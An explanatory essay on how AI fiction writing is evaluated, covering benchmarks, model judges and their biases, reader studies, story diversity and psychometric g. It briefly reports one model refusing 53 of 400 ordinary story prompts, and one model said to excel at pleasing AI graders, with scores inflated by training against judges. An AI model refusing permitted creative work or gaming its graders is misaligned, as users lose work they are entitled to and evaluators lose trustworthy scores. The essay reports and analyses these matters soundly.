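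The professional stories passed 84.7 per cent of the tests, compared with 30 per cent for Claude's and 9 per cent for ChatGPT's. The professional stories set a high standard, since they came from *The New Yorker*, which publishes some of the world's best-known writers. The models tested are now several generations old. The method is also slow, because three experts had to answer 14 questions about each of 48 stories, giving 2,016 answers in all. New models are released far too often to repeat this for each one.

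### Rubrics and model judges

Most newer benchmarks use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. One of the best known is the Creative Writing test in EQ-Bench, a group of benchmarks that began with a test of emotional intelligence. The Japanese guide *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* describes how the current version works.

The model under test responds three times to each of 32 prompts, for a total of 96 pieces. The prompts require skills that are difficult for language models, such as writing humour, romance and non-human narrators, and keeping track of where people are in a room. The developer chose them because the judge could no longer tell the best models apart on the previous version.

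The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, first scores each piece separately against a rubric, a list of criteria. The average is the tested model's rough starting rating. The judge then compares the model's pieces with those of similarly rated models on nine criteria, including believable characters, coherence and avoiding excessive metaphor. For each criterion, it picks the better piece and marks the margin with one to five plus signs. Software converts the results into a new rating, and the comparisons continue until the rating settles. The procedure costs about $10 per model.

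The judge also writes explanations for its scores. In an example from EQ-Bench's *Sample Outputs*, GPT-4 had to imitate the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The judge wrote that the prose was functional but lacked Asimov's precision and clarity, and noted that he was known for a plain style. An author could learn from that comment, but a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the score is right.

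These short pieces can't test whether a model keeps a long plot consistent. EQ-Bench lists a separate Longform Writing test for this, in which a model plans a story and then writes it in instalments.

WritingBench covers much more than fiction. According to *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), it has 1,200 prompts in six broad domains, including technical and persuasive writing. Each prompt has its own five criteria, so the rubric for a legal notice differs from the rubric for a fairy tale. A smaller model trained for the purpose scores each response from 1 to 10 on each criterion, with a written justification.

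*WritingBench* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, states that its researchers used language models to collect the smaller judge's 50,000 training examples, so the judge has probably inherited some of the larger models' preferences. "LongWriter-Zero" instead describes the examples as human-annotated. In the first published results, from March 2025, ChatGPT-4o averaged 8.16, and its scores in the six domains all fell between 8.1 and 8.4. With so little variation, it's hard to tell whether the model is better at some kinds of writing than at others.

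### Ten required elements

Lech Mazur's benchmark resembles Lovelace 2.0. Every story must include ten assigned elements, among them a character, an object, a setting, a motivation and a tone. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the original version, in which each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words. Seven language models scored the stories from 0 to 10 on a 16-question rubric, which covered literary quality and how well the story used each element.

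The required elements make stories by different models easier to compare. They also reward skill at fitting ten unrelated elements into 500 words, which human authors rarely need. A model that is very good at following instructions may do well even if its stories are dull.

Mazur has since replaced the 0-to-10 scores with comparisons, in which model judges read two stories written for the same ten elements and report which is better and by how much. His April 2026 leaderboard covers 23 models and puts GPT-5.4 first, with a rating of 4.04 and an estimated 92 per cent chance of beating a typical rival. Claude Opus 4.7 came third, after two settings of GPT-5.4, but it refused 53 of the 400 story prompts. Refused prompts don't count towards the ratings, so the ratings could mislead someone who needs a model that reliably writes a story.

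Epoch AI stopped updating its copy of the benchmark after this change and labels it "Flawed". The new ratings are relative to the other models in the comparison, so adding a strong model can lower another model's rating even if that model's stories haven't changed. The old scores didn't have this problem, but model judges tend to give all the best models similar marks out of ten, and direct comparison separates them better.

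### What a rating means

Many pairwise leaderboards use the Elo scale from chess. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose model A is rated 1,500 and model B is rated 1,400. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. A's expected win rate is 1/1.56, or 64 per cent, so readers would still be expected to prefer B's story in more than one comparison out of three. If the ratings were equal, each model would be expected to win half the time.

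Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, rates language models by public vote. Users submit their own prompts, see answers from two anonymous models and pick the one they prefer (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). A separate category ranks models only on creative-writing prompts. TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026) reports the overall text ratings from early July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 led with 1,509 and GPT-5.5 had 1,481. Under the rating formula, that 28-point gap gives Claude Fable 5 an expected win rate of 54 per cent against GPT-5.5. The overall ratings also include votes on questions about cooking and code, so they can't show which model tells the best stories.

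The Elo formula doesn't apply directly to EQ-Bench's ratings, although they look similar to Elo ratings. EQ-Bench accounts for the size of each win, then stretches the scale so that DeepSeek-R1 always has 1,500 points and Ministral 3B, a much weaker model, always has 200. Stretching the scale changes how many points correspond to a given win rate, so a 100-point lead on EQ-Bench doesn't necessarily mean a 64 per cent win rate.

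LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* listed 13 models in May 2026 and put Grok-4.1 Thinking first, with a rating of 1,721.9. The ranking may be unreliable because it mixes such ratings with a score of 87.5 per cent for a Qwen model, which must come from a different scale.

### The leaders disagree

Human experts also make pairwise comparisons. Surge AI, which supplies human ratings to AI developers, created Hemingway-bench by having screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other experienced writers make more than 5,000 blind comparisons. The prompts include requests for bedtime stories, verse in the style of the 1950s Beat poets, business writing and everyday messages.

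| Benchmark | Judges | Leader | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemingway-bench | Expert writers | Gemini 3 Flash | Models from around the end of 2025 |
| Mazur's pairwise version | Several language models | GPT-5.4 | April 2026 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 | Claude | Grok-4.1 Thinking | May 2026 |
| Arena, all text prompts | The public | Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 |

The lists differ partly because they were made at different times. Each includes models that the others don't, and all of them predate GPT-6.2 Astra. But they disagree about more than first place. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro were the top two for Surge AI's experts, while the closely related Gemini 3.1 Pro came 15th of 23 on Mazur's leaderboard, where a fast version of Grok 4.1 came 18th. The models aren't identical and the prompts differ, but gaps this large suggest that the benchmarks measure different things. A developer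 could therefore probably find a benchmark that favors its new model.

### How often judges agree with readers

Some benchmarks test models as judges of stories rather than as writers. In *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a model reads two stories from Reddit and has to pick the one readers preferred, as shown by their reactions. The test set contains 2,480 pairs, and another 43,827 are available for training.

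The researchers used the training pairs to build reward models, which learn to predict human preferences. One kind assigns each story a score $s$ and uses the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

This curve is the same as Elo's, in different units. Training raises the score of the story that readers preferred and lowers the other story's score. A second kind of reward model writes its verdict as text, and the two kinds were equally accurate.

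| Judge | Human standard | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without special training | Reddit readers' choice between two stories | 73 |
| Reward models trained on LitBench | Reddit readers' choice between two stories | 78 |
| WritingBench's judge | Human judgements of many kinds of writing | 83 |
| EQ-Bench's judge, according to Surge AI | Expert writers' choice between two responses | As low as 43 |
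| Best existing reward model on StoryRMB | People's choice of one story from four | 66.3 |

*StoryAlign* (2026) introduced StoryRMB, a benchmark of 1,133 human-checked examples. Each has one preferred story and three rejected ones, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. On LitBench, guessing would get half the pairs right, so the 66.3 per cent on StoryRMB is not necessarily worse than the 73 per cent on LitBench. If the three comparisons were independent, a judge with 73 per cent accuracy on pairs would rank the preferred story above all three others only 39 per cent of the time.

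The judges have clearly improved since 2023, when Chakrabarty and colleagues had three language models apply their checklist and found almost no correlation between the models' answers and the experts'. No judge will agree with readers every time, because readers disagree with one another. If two experts agree on a single checklist question only about 70 per cent of the time, a judge that matches Reddit readers on 78 per cent of pairs may be close to the limit for that material.

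But Reddit readers and professional writers may want different things from a story. The trained judges learned from Reddit preferences, and Fein and colleagues tested them on other Reddit preferences, so the 78 per cent is an in-domain result. They also ran an online study with human readers to check the judges' rankings of new stories by language models. Neither test shows whether the judges' rankings would match an editor's.

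Surge AI's figure of 43 per cent is the most worrying, because a coin toss would agree with the experts half the time. It is also the least reliable, because it is a minimum rather than an average and Surge AI sells the expert judgement that its analysis recommends. The figure also comes from a judge based on Claude 3.7, an older model than the one in the Japanese guide.

### Order, length and ornament

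A model judge may favour whichever story it reads first. *EnGRICH* (2026) handles this by running each of the 2,480 LitBench pairs in both orders and averaging the accuracy across the 4,960 comparisons. A judge that always picked the first story would be right once per pair and score 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Mazur instead measures how much his judges favour the first position and subtracts that bias from their margins.

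Judges also tend to prefer longer answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* attributes this bias to the amount of information in an answer, as distinct from its quality. More information can be useful in a factual answer but doesn't by itself make a story better.

EQ-Bench limits this bias by cutting each piece to 4,000 characters, about 700 words in English, before comparing it. This removes the ending of any longer story, although a good ending was one of the 14 things the experts looked for. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) avoids the problem by using 263 pairs of matched length. Eleven professional evaluators trained for eight hours, then scored each piece from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The benchmark kept a pair only if at least two of three evaluators agreed and the scores differed by at least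 one point. This makes the answers more trustworthy but removes the close calls, which are the hardest cases for a judge.

The most specific evidence that models tend to write ornate prose is an example from Surge AI. A user asked for a short story about leaving high school for college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One model used four metaphors in its first five sentences and continued the story until the narrator had a law degree and an ex-wife. Several experts unanimously preferred the plainer version by Gemini 3 Flash.

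EQ-Bench's judge preferred the ornate story on seven of its nine criteria, including coherence and following instructions, with 28 plus signs in total. Gemini's story won only on avoiding verbosity and avoiding poetic overload, with three plus signs. EQ-Bench includes those two criteria to discourage overwriting, and the judge did penalize the ornate story on both. But the story's metaphors also seem to have raised its marks for originality, atmosphere and writing quality, which far outweighed the penalty. This example shows that adding a criterion may not remove a bias, but it is a single case chosen by a critic, so it can't show how often this happens.

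A judge may also favour writing that resembles its own. The Japanese guide quotes EQ-Bench's warning that the benchmark doesn't control for this, so Claude's judgments could favour Claude models. A panel of judges from different companies would reduce the effect of any one judge's preferences, but it would help less with preferences that language models share, such as for certain stock phrases. EQ-Bench reports how often each model uses such phrases and how much it repeats itself, so readers can see when a highly rated model does a lot of both.

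Human voters have weaknesses too. Surge AI argues that Arena users often decide within seconds, which favours stories that make a strong first impression. It mentions a story in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. A hurried reader could easily miss the inconsistency.

All these methods judge one story or one pair of stories at a time. Gwern points out in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* that they therefore don't penalize a model for writing much the same story every time.

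EQ-Bench has also tested how reliable the judges are. Its *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes a 2024 version of the test in which a judge scored writing by 19 models on 36 narrow criteria. The results included how closely the judge's scores matched the models' Arena ratings and how widely the scores were spread. A wide spread helps distinguish the models, but only if the judge ranks them correctly.

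### Tests that need no literary judge

Another approach is to test a part of storytelling that has right answers. FlawedFictions, described in the 2026 survey of narrative methods, tests whether a model can detect plot holes. Performance fell sharply as the stories got longer, much as it did with longer versions of the same puzzle. The test doesn't measure writing skill directly, but a model that can't find a contradiction in someone else's story is unlikely to remove one from its own.

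Games provide another way to check consistency. In D20 Bench's *Independent Analysis of AI Game Masters*, a model runs a fantasy role-playing game by describing the world, responding to a player's actions and applying the rules. Ordinary software grades the results instead of another model. Grok 4.7 led with 95 per cent on a measure that combines adventures finished without errors and correct rulings, ahead of Gemini 4 Neon with 93 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 92. The benchmark has a storytelling category, but code can only check facts about the game, such as whether a dead character stays dead, and can't measure whether the adventure was exciting. *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026) is another recent attempt to test interactive stories.

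### When the judge becomes the teacher

A reliable judge would also let developers train models to write better stories, since a reward model can take the place of the answer checker. They can even use a reward model without changing the writing model's weights, by having it pick the best of several drafts. *StoryAlign* describes a reward model trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories. When the researchers used it this way, it generally chose stories closer to human preferences.

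Storytelling scores are harder to interpret when the judge that scores the benchmark has also been used to select drafts or train the model. If a model writes eight drafts and submits the one the judge rates highest, its score will almost certainly rise, even if human readers notice no improvement. Training against the judge can have the same effect, and the developers of DeepSeek-R1 avoided neural reward models in mathematics because of that risk. Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

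A good storytelling score is evidence of transfer only if the developers haven't trained the model on fiction or against a judge similar to the one that scored it. A test of transfer from mathematics would need human readers to compare stories the model wrote before and after its mathematics training, without knowing which were which.

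## How good and how varied are the stories models write?

Ordinary readers often like short fiction by language models as much as fiction by people, or more. Readers with training in creative writing have been harder to please, although many of them liked the writing of models trained on a single author's books. These readers judged one or two texts at a time, too few to show how often a model repeats itself. Researchers who collect many stories from the same model keep finding the same plots.

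### A contest with a novelist

*Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with Patricio Pron, a prize-winning novelist who writes in Spanish. Each proposed 30 titles for imaginary films, then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for each of the 60 titles. GPT-4 wrote its synopses once in Spanish and once in English. Six critics and literary scholars scored the texts from 0 to 3 without knowing who had written them.

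Pron averaged 1.94 for creativity, about twice GPT-4's score in either language. The gap was wider for originality of style, where he averaged 1.70 and GPT-4 averaged 0.63 in English and 0.36 in Spanish. GPT-4 received the top mark for creativity 11 times, but no text received it from more than one expert.

GPT-4 wrote better when Pron chose the title. Its score for originality of style was 57 per cent higher with his titles than with its own, so part of its weakness was in choosing what to write about. Pron's scores were about the same whoever chose the title. He told the researchers that he disliked GPT-4's titles and tried to take them "in completely different directions".

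GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, and a film synopsis is not a finished story. The contest also involved only one novelist, whom the researchers chose because he was among the best of his generation.

### Where experts and other readers differ

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with less famous writers and used many more readers. Its 28 writers came from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. They wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. For each author, the writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same 20 sample excerpts, description of the style and outline of the passage's content.

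For 30 of the authors, the researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works, leaving out the passages the writers had to imitate. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged pairs of passages, though the writers never judged their own. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which readers chose the model's passage.

| Readers | Question | Prompt only | After fine-tuning |
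|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27 | 58 |
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29 | 74 |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57 | 70 |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51 | 80 |

The prompt-only figures are converted from the paper's odds ratios with the formula that reproduces its published percentages for the fine-tuned models. The trained writers' odds ratio of 8.16 for style corresponds to 74 per cent, or about three wins for every loss rather than eight. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) describe what appears to be the same experiment but report that experts preferred human writing in 82.7 per cent of cases before fine-tuning, perhaps because they counted the votes differently.

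When explaining their choices, general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. Trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and how imagery and sentence structure contributed to the meaning. In the prompt-only comparisons, the trained writers agreed with one another moderately well about quality (kappa of 0.41), while the general readers' agreement was hardly better than chance (kappa of 0.08). The general readers' overall preference for the models therefore doesn't reflect a shared standard of good writing.

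Imitation favours a fine-tuned model. The model here had trained on the author's complete works except the passages to be imitated, while the human writers worked from 20 excerpts and whatever they had read before. The human writers also had to give up their own voices. The result doesn't show that a model could develop a distinctive style of its own.

It does show that GPT-4o could do better than the style that trained writers disliked. AI-detection software flagged 97 per cent of the prompt-only passages but only 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning and generating text cost a median of $81 per author. The fine-tuning probably brought out an ability the model already had from pretraining, since so little training is unlikely to have taught it to write from scratch.

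### Newer blind comparisons

A model's result also depends on the human writing it is compared with. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 amateur stories from Reddit with 100 by five language models. Human readers rated the two groups almost equally for creativity, with averages of 3.16 out of 5 for the amateurs' stories and 3.27 for the models'. The models' stories scored significantly higher on only two of 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration. Those two differences may be due to chance, because testing 11 qualities makes it more likely that some will differ significantly by chance alone.

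*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) used better human stories, ten winners of a flash-fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each to a one-sentence premise, then wrote a new story from the premise alone. Readers generally enjoyed GPT-4o's versions more. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and AI, and 54 per cent preferred the AI's. As FlowingData (2026) points out, those passages were short and isolated, so the writer didn't have to stay coherent for long.

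Readers may also respond to what they believe about the author. For *Bot or not*, researchers at Villanova University gave 1,498 adults a story by either a person or ChatGPT. They told half that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Readers rated the AI story as better and more absorbing, but they rated either story higher when they believed a person had written it. According to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), the published version of the study has nearly 2,000 participants, who couldn't tell the AI story from the human one.

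*Know Your Author* (2026) found that labelling stories as human or AI had no reliable effect on readers' ratings. Stories labelled as human averaged 4.72, those labelled as AI 4.52, and those without a label 4.37. With only about 250 readers, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

People may not buy the same kinds of stories they choose in a survey. Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* mentions a study of more than 14,000 self-published books in which titles with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. People who generate books quickly may spend less on editing and advertising, so lower sales aren't direct evidence of worse prose.

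### Stories that resolve too early

One pair of stories from Klinge and colleagues illustrates what trained readers may be objecting to. In the prize-winning story, a father drinks on a park bench and remembers screaming his daughter's name in a playground, with no idea where she was. In GPT-4o's version, a father holds a stuffed lion in a dark room and ends by resolving to honour his daughter's memory and change.

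Klinge and colleagues call such writing kitsch, meaning competent work in a conventional form that relies on emotions nearly everyone shares. They asked 101 readers which story in each pair was "kitschier", and 59.5 per cent of the votes went to the model's story. That share was 85.1 per cent among readers who took kitsch to mean emotionally charged writing and 31.8 per cent among those who took it to mean bad art. Readers could therefore recognise a story as sentimental without thinking it was bad.

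*Spoiler Alert* (2026) measured a related weakness, how predictable a story becomes as it goes on. Stories from *The New Yorker* kept their tension toward the end, while stories by leading models became predictable well before it. The models still scored higher on EQ-Bench, which uses a model as the judge, with 81 to 84 against 44 to 78 for the human collections. The rubric seems to reward fluent, complete stories and give little credit for suspense.

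Newer models still have trouble leaving a question open. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) scored stories on separate features of good fiction, including whether a mystery remains unresolved. On that test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored below 8 per cent, compared with 32.2 per cent for a model the researchers had trained for fiction. The researchers suggest that assistants learn to answer questions and remove uncertainty, whereas a novelist often has to delay the answer. If so, training for helpfulness transfers negatively to suspense. However, the researchers designed both the test and the model that did best on it, and 32.2 per cent is still low.

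*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) used language models to measure how surprising passages by professionals and models were, and found the models' passages less surprising. A model usually assigns higher probability to its own writing than to other writing, which may explain part of the difference. However, Tutone and colleagues found that human readers gave slightly higher ratings to less surprising text. A story with predictable wording can also have an unexpected plot.

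### The same story again

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers found these writers' stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers benefited most. But the stories were more alike than those written without AI.

Other experiments have found the same pattern. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises three studies of essays in which each human essay added roughly two to eight times as much variety to the collection as a GPT-4 essay. It also describes an experiment in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced more similar ideas.

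*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) looked for repetition in the plots that models write. In a very short story by Franz Kafka, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to "Give it up!" and turns away. The researchers gave GPT-4 the opening and asked for 100 continuations. None resembled Kafka's ending. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and a bakery appeared as a landmark in 16.

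To measure such echoes, the researchers cut a story off at several points and had a model continue it many times from each one. They then counted how many continuations contained an event similar to a given event in the original. Events that rarely recur score high, and a recurrence lowers the score more when the model has seen only a little of the story. They tested 100 stories with GPT-4 and Llama 3. Plot elements from the models' stories recurred often, even across the two models, while those from human stories rarely did.

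*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also found that a single model gives similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and that different models give answers similar to each other's. Switching to another company's model may therefore add less variety than a writer would expect.

These comparisons are a little unfair to the models. A plot event from a human story can be rare among GPT-4's continuations because people write differently from GPT-4, even if people often repeat one another. Comparing 100 attempts by one model with one attempt each by 100 people is also uneven, because a single novelist who continued the same opening 100 times might repeat herself too. But millions of people use the same few models, so a plot that a model often produces can spread much further than a novelist's favourite.

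### Measuring variety and quality together

*NoveltyBench* (2025) asks a model the same question several times and counts how many answers are genuinely different. As *String Seed of Thought* (2025) explains, a trained classifier sorts the answers into groups that are equivalent for practical purposes, and the number of groups is the Distinct score. A second score, Utility, also takes quality into account:

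$$\text{Utility}_k = \frac{1-p}{1-p^k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i$$

Here $k$ is the number of answers and $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, from 1 to 10. The value $n_i$ is 1 if the answer differs from all the earlier ones and 0 if it repeats one. The user's patience, $p$, is 0.8, so each answer counts a little less than the one before.

Suppose a model writes four stories about a lost dog.

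| Attempt | Plot | Quality | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The dog finds its way home | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | The same, with new names | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | The dog chooses a new family | 6 | 0.64 | 3.84 |
| 4 | The dog finds its way home in the snow | 8 | 0.512 | 0 |

The model's stories have two distinct plots. Their contributions add up to 11.84, and multiplying by 0.2/(1 − 0.8⁴), or about 0.339, gives a Utility of 4.0. A second model whose four stories each score 6 but have different plots gets a Utility of 6.0. The second model is better for someone looking for ideas, though the first is better for someone who wants only one story.

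Claude 3 Opus gave an average of 2.04 distinct answers out of ten to each question, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 1.94. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. A reward model assigned the quality scores, so they can be wrong in the same ways as other automatic judgements of writing.

### Why post-training may narrow the range

Klinge and colleagues argue that pretraining already favours convention, because it teaches a model to predict the most common continuations. But the model also learns how likely less common ones are. If it chose each token with exactly the probability it had learned, it should in principle produce unusual stories about as often as they appear in its training text.

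Post-training changes those probabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model learns to produce text that a reward model scores highly. Developers commonly include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal result of such training is:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}(y)$ are the probabilities of producing story $y$ before and after training, $r(y)$ is the story's reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, ten endings might be equally likely before training, with one earning a reward 0.2 higher than each of the others because slightly more people like it. If $\beta$ is 0.1, training makes that ending $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as each of the others. This slight preference raises its share from 10 to 45 per cent.

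The reward also applies to each story separately, so the model gains nothing by writing a different one next time. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can have a similar effect. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training mostly made a small model more likely to produce solutions to contest problems that it could already produce before. That helps in algebra, where one correct solution is enough, but it would be worse for a writer who wants a range of ideas.

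Klinge and colleagues didn't measure how much each stage of training contributes. Researchers could measure this by counting the distinct plots the same model produces before and after post-training. They would also need to check quality, because a model that has only been pretrained may write varied but mostly incoherent stories.

### Getting the variety back

The simplest way to make stories more varied is to raise the temperature setting, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. But some of those tokens are unlikely because they are wrong. Marco and colleagues kept GPT-4 Turbo's temperature at 1 because higher values sometimes damaged its grammar, particularly in Spanish. GPT-4 was also running at a temperature of 1 when it kept sending Kafka's traveller to the second left, so a low temperature didn't cause that repetition.

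Changing the request avoids this sameness. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having AI generate 300 plots in the roles of ten characters. An analysis of the plots' meaning confirmed that they were varied, and people then wrote stories with or without them. The researchers suggest that the sameness may come largely from everyone using AI in the same way. Pron's titles helped GPT-4 similarly, because an unusual request led it to a more original style.

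A third approach is to train for variety directly. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) fine-tuned two small models with a reward for both originality and value, then used NoveltyBench to measure variety and quality separately. Both scores matter because a model could easily become more varied by getting worse. Tutone and colleagues found that readers tended to give slightly lower ratings to stories whose sentences differed more in meaning, and they suggest that too many unconnected ideas can make a story hard to follow.

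### Consistency in long stories

The blind comparisons with known lengths used texts of about 600 words or less, so they provide little evidence about longer fiction. A writer has few chances to forget something in a short passage. If a writer leaves contradictions at random, on average one every hundred pages, a two-page story will be free of them about 98 per cent of the time, but a 300-page novel only about 5 per cent.

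In 2025, Chakrabarty and colleagues used short excerpts partly because they thought models couldn't yet maintain coherence, theme and plot across thousands of words without human help, though they expected models to manage it eventually. The book-writing study found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were particularly strong on tests of local consistency and clarity, which concern how well neighbouring parts of a story fit together. But a story can be consistent from one paragraph to the next and still have a detail in chapter 20 that contradicts chapter 2. In earlier tests, models got worse at finding plot holes as stories got longer, which suggests that consistency across a whole book is harder.

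Software can keep a list of characters and events for the model, and a person can correct mistakes between chapters. A novel produced this way may be good enough to publish, but it is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

### Does training on mathematics and code help fiction?

The experiments that trained models in one domain and tested them in others didn't grade fiction, so they provide only indirect evidence about it. Huan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on mathematics left traces of mathematical working in a resignation email, and this training would probably have harmed a short story too. Reinforcement learning changed the email far less, so it might leave fiction mostly unchanged, though it could still make stories less varied.

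Comparing released models doesn't settle whether skill in mathematics transfers to writing stories. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both did well on altered math contest problems but ranked far apart on Lech Mazur's leaderboard for stories. However, their developers may have trained them on different amounts of fiction, and language models judged the stories.

Commentators noticed a similar gap in October 2026, shortly after OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. In an exchange collected by Zvi, the journalist Matthew Yglesias called AI "kinda mid at writing". The investor Paul Graham replied that developers apparently hadn't made much effort to train it to write well. Graham assumes that good writing needs its own training, which would mean that little had transferred from mathematics.

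Zvi doubts that neglect is the main reason, because better writing would be worth a lot of money. He thinks most users may like the current style, although he suspects they will tire of it. General readers often preferred the models' work in the blind comparisons, which gives some support to the idea that users like the style. Zvi's opinions are about writing in general, but they suggest that transfer to fiction may be hard to measure. If developers train a model to please the average user, a novelist may see no improvement in its stories even when its underlying ability has improved.

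### What a story can show about general intelligence

A weak story is poor evidence that a model lacks general intelligence. Plenty of intelligent people write bad fiction, and a model's default style may hide what it can do, as the change in GPT-4o after fine-tuning showed. A character who knows something she could not have learned is stronger evidence than a cliché, because it suggests that the model has lost track of the story's world, while a cliché may only reflect what the reward model scored highly.

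A strong story shows that a model can combine plot, character and language to satisfy a reader, but the model may have learned this skill from the enormous amount of fiction in its training data rather than from another domain. A good answer to a very odd request is better evidence of generalisation, and a long story that stays consistent without human correction would be better still.

Researchers also need to read more than one story to judge how varied a model's writing is. Any one set of GPT-4's directions to the station would look like a sensible continuation of Kafka's opening, and the lack of variety is clear only across all 100 continuations.

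## Is there one general ability behind the scores?

Language models that do well on mathematics benchmarks usually do well on tests of programming, science and law too. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test also tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single ability, general intelligence or *g*, lay behind all the scores. Researchers have since applied similar methods to language models and found that one number summarises much of the difference between models. That number may not measure a single ability, because more training could make a model better at many unrelated tasks.

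### The general factor in people

People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Across a wide range of tests, the average correlation between people's scores is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the scores rise together in a perfectly straight line. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could produce these correlations. The largest is usually a general factor, which accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in scores (how much they differ from person to person). Narrower abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, account for part of the rest.

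Psychologists still disagree about why test scores correlate. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain it. The pattern can exist without the capacity. Thomson's sampling theory, from 1916, holds that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small skills. Suppose there are 100 independent and equally important skills, and each test uses 60 of them, picked at random. Two tests will share about 36 skills on average, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, even though no skill is general.

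Another theory, mutualism, holds that separate abilities help one another develop. In a language model, that would be positive transfer between domains.

### Five invented models

These invented scores show how the method works on language models. Model A is the oldest and model E the newest.

| Model | Algebra | Programming | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
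| C | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 70 |

Algebra scores correlate at 0.9 with programming and 0.8 with contracts, and programming and contracts correlate at 0.6. Principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis, puts the tests on a common scale and then finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. Here the three tests have similar weights in that sum, which accounts for 85 per cent of the variance.

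The result depends on which models are in the table. Among the three newest, the correlation between algebra and contracts is only 0.5.

A general factor doesn't depend on how good the models are, so it can't show that they have reached any particular level of intelligence. Adding 20 points to every model's contracts score would leave all the correlations unchanged, and five very weak models could have an equally strong general factor. Researchers have also found general factors in dogs and deer.

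### One factor or three?

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed results from HELM, a large collection of language tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used public results from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared base models.

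| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors: 33, 31 and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor: 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | First component: nearly 80%; first three: about 97% |

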